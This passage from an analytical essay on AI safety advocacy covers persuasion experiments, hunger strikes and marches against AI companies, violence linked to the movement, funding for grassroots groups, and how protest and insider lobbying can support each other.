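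Charbel concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, so advocates must make their case repeatedly. That may be too pessimistic, because officials often have weaker opinions about AI than voters have about immigration, and nearly half of the uncommitted politicians ControlAI met later signed its statement. The experiments are a clearer warning to anyone planning a mass movement, because 100,000 good conversations might win over only about 3,000 people. Conversations about AI that start with a family's own worries may work better than a lecture on extinction, but this needs testing.

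### Hunger strikes and marches

AI protests have grown since 2025, though from a very low level. The turnout figure for the San Francisco march in March 2026 comes from Transformer, and the figures for the 21 November rally and the London march come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A handful of people | Stop developing frontier AI |
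| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and about 200 | Companies should agree to pause if all the others do |
| 20 October 2026 | National Walkout to Freeze AI | Rallies across the United States | Freeze AI development and regulate it |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | One person, briefly joined by another | Any one of eight conditions |
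| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Regulate AI and stop building huge data centres |

The 2025 hunger strikes drew publicity but did not change the companies' policies. Guido Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and delivered a letter asking its head, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. He inspired Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet to fast outside DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. UnHerd (2026) reports that several national publications covered the protest but that neither company responded.

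The strikes also helped keep a small group of organisers together. Trazzi went on to organise Stop the AI Race, where Elmore and Nate Soares spoke. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which for years had treated persuading the public as a distraction. His presence was a sign of how far opinion within the field had moved.

Elliot Callender, 22, began the latest hunger strike outside Anthropic. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists his eight conditions for ending it. Anthropic could meet one by putting the warning "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Others include a treaty to halt AI research and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours. Anthropic has already told investors that AI could end humanity, so the warning is less absurd than it sounds. But a company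 has little reason to reward a tactic that anyone could repeat. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

A hunger strike can succeed by shaming its target or by winning attention from people with power over that target. Shame works best when the public already blames the target for the strikers' suffering, as when prisoners strike against their government, but AI companies can treat a stranger's fast as his own decision. Winning attention is a more realistic aim, but strikers who want it would do better to ask legislators for one specific measure. Callender has moved in this direction by asking Californians to call the governor's office and request a special legislative session.

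The effect of the marches is harder to judge. Attendance grew several-fold between March and late November, but those months also included the agent attacks and Jacob Coxon's warning. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the October protesters outside OpenAI wanted Congress to introduce more thoughtful regulation. Members of Congress introduced two stronger bills six weeks later, but they also had the November elections and months of alarming news to consider. Protesters can fairly claim to have added to the pressure on Congress, but nobody yet knows how much.

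The London march also shows how easily protests about AI can take on other causes. The climate group Extinction Rebellion organised it with Pull the Plug, and one of the march's main complaints was the growth of data centres. This may bring thousands of experienced protesters to the issue, but it may also convince officials that the marchers would oppose data centres even if the models in them were safe.

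### Threats and violence

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Reichstadter helped found a more confrontational group, Stop AI, which has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives and their home addresses. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all intimidation. An open forum can't vet everyone who joins, but his posts gave journalists a reason to mention PauseAI whenever they wrote about the attack.

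Violent language can harm a movement even when nobody acts on it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wanted somebody who could speak to ordinary people and hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public work. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to what AI companies were doing by burning down their laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

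Many people online cheered the attack on Altman's house. This is poor evidence of what the wider public thinks, since people with strong feelings post more than indifferent ones. Officials may start to associate safety groups' warnings with threats and stop meeting with the groups. Companies would also have a good reason to close their buildings to visitors and hide the names of staff, which would make it harder for employees to speak to critics.

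Transformer argues that an organised movement would reduce such violence by giving frightened people something useful to do. It points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to regular attacks on oil executives. This is reassuring, but someone who expects everyone to die within a few years may feel less able to wait for an election. Groups that spread that belief therefore have a particular duty to watch their forums, report threats and offer lawful ways to act.

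### Who pays for grassroots work?

Vael Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 2026) is a guide to grassroots AI safety groups. Gates considers these groups badly underfunded and says more money would be useful within weeks. Groups that are always short of money learn to plan small, so they may miss their chance when the public suddenly pays attention.

The guide is useful for finding groups but can't show which ones work. The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates also founded Humans in Control, a group in this field that was a partner in the October walkout. A donor would need figures the groups can't easily inflate, such as how many members come back after their first event and how many legislators' offices confirm hearing from them.

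Gates complains of too little money and Leicht of too much because they are describing different organisations. Election networks such as Public First have raised tens of millions of dollars, while groups that organise volunteers have far less. Both writers want donors to support a wider range of groups, but they disagree more about how quickly to act. Gates thinks there is little time left to slow AI down, whereas Leicht warns that a new group needs time to recruit respected staff and test its message before it spends heavily. A sensible compromise would be to give small groups enough to hire organisers now and make larger grants depend on results.

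*Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposes a cheaper kind of organisation called Firebell. Its members would endorse a single statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then spread the message however they liked, perhaps by talking to relatives, writing to politicians or ringing bells outside AI companies. Having only one short statement should make it harder for other causes to take over the group. But Firebell would make no specific demands of governments, and the researcher Richard Ngo has warned that raising alarm without a concrete proposal can make matters worse. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for example, spread concern about AI risk and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

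### When do the two approaches help each other?

A broad coalition is better at blocking a measure than at writing one. The groups that defeated the 2025 moratorium only had to agree that it was bad. When the same allies faced a bill that helped some and hurt others, the safety groups had much less room to negotiate. They could stay flexible by promising partners their support on a particular vote instead of committing to a permanent position.

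Outside pressure helps insiders most when they have a proposal ready. In Britain, moderate groups already had proposals on insulation when road blockades made insulation a national issue. Legislators working on AI also had bills prepared before the incidents of 2026. If protesters make politicians eager to act but nobody offers a workable measure, the politicians may choose something quick and useless. Without public pressure, an insider with an excellent draft can wait years for politicians to act on it.

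The two approaches also need separate organisations. Charbel says international institutions are reluctant to admit groups they regard purely as campaigners, so an adviser who protests outside a ministry may lose access to its officials. If different people protest and advise, the protests can make the advisers' requests look moderate. This works only if officials can tell the two groups apart, but the field is so small that the same donors and speakers are often involved in both.

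But separation can go too far. If advisers privately share the protesters' fears but leave those fears out of every document, officials may reasonably conclude that the protesters are exaggerating. Charbel describes how AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside international summits, gets round this by inviting outside researchers to present the most alarming view to diplomats who would not otherwise hear it. This lets the organisers keep their good relations with governments.

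Timing causes the hardest conflicts. An adviser may need campaigners to stay quiet while a nervous minister considers a small concession, but campaigners have to act while the public is paying attention, and neither can be sure of another chance. Regular contact would at least let the adviser explain the possible concession and let the campaigners decide whether it is worth waiting for.
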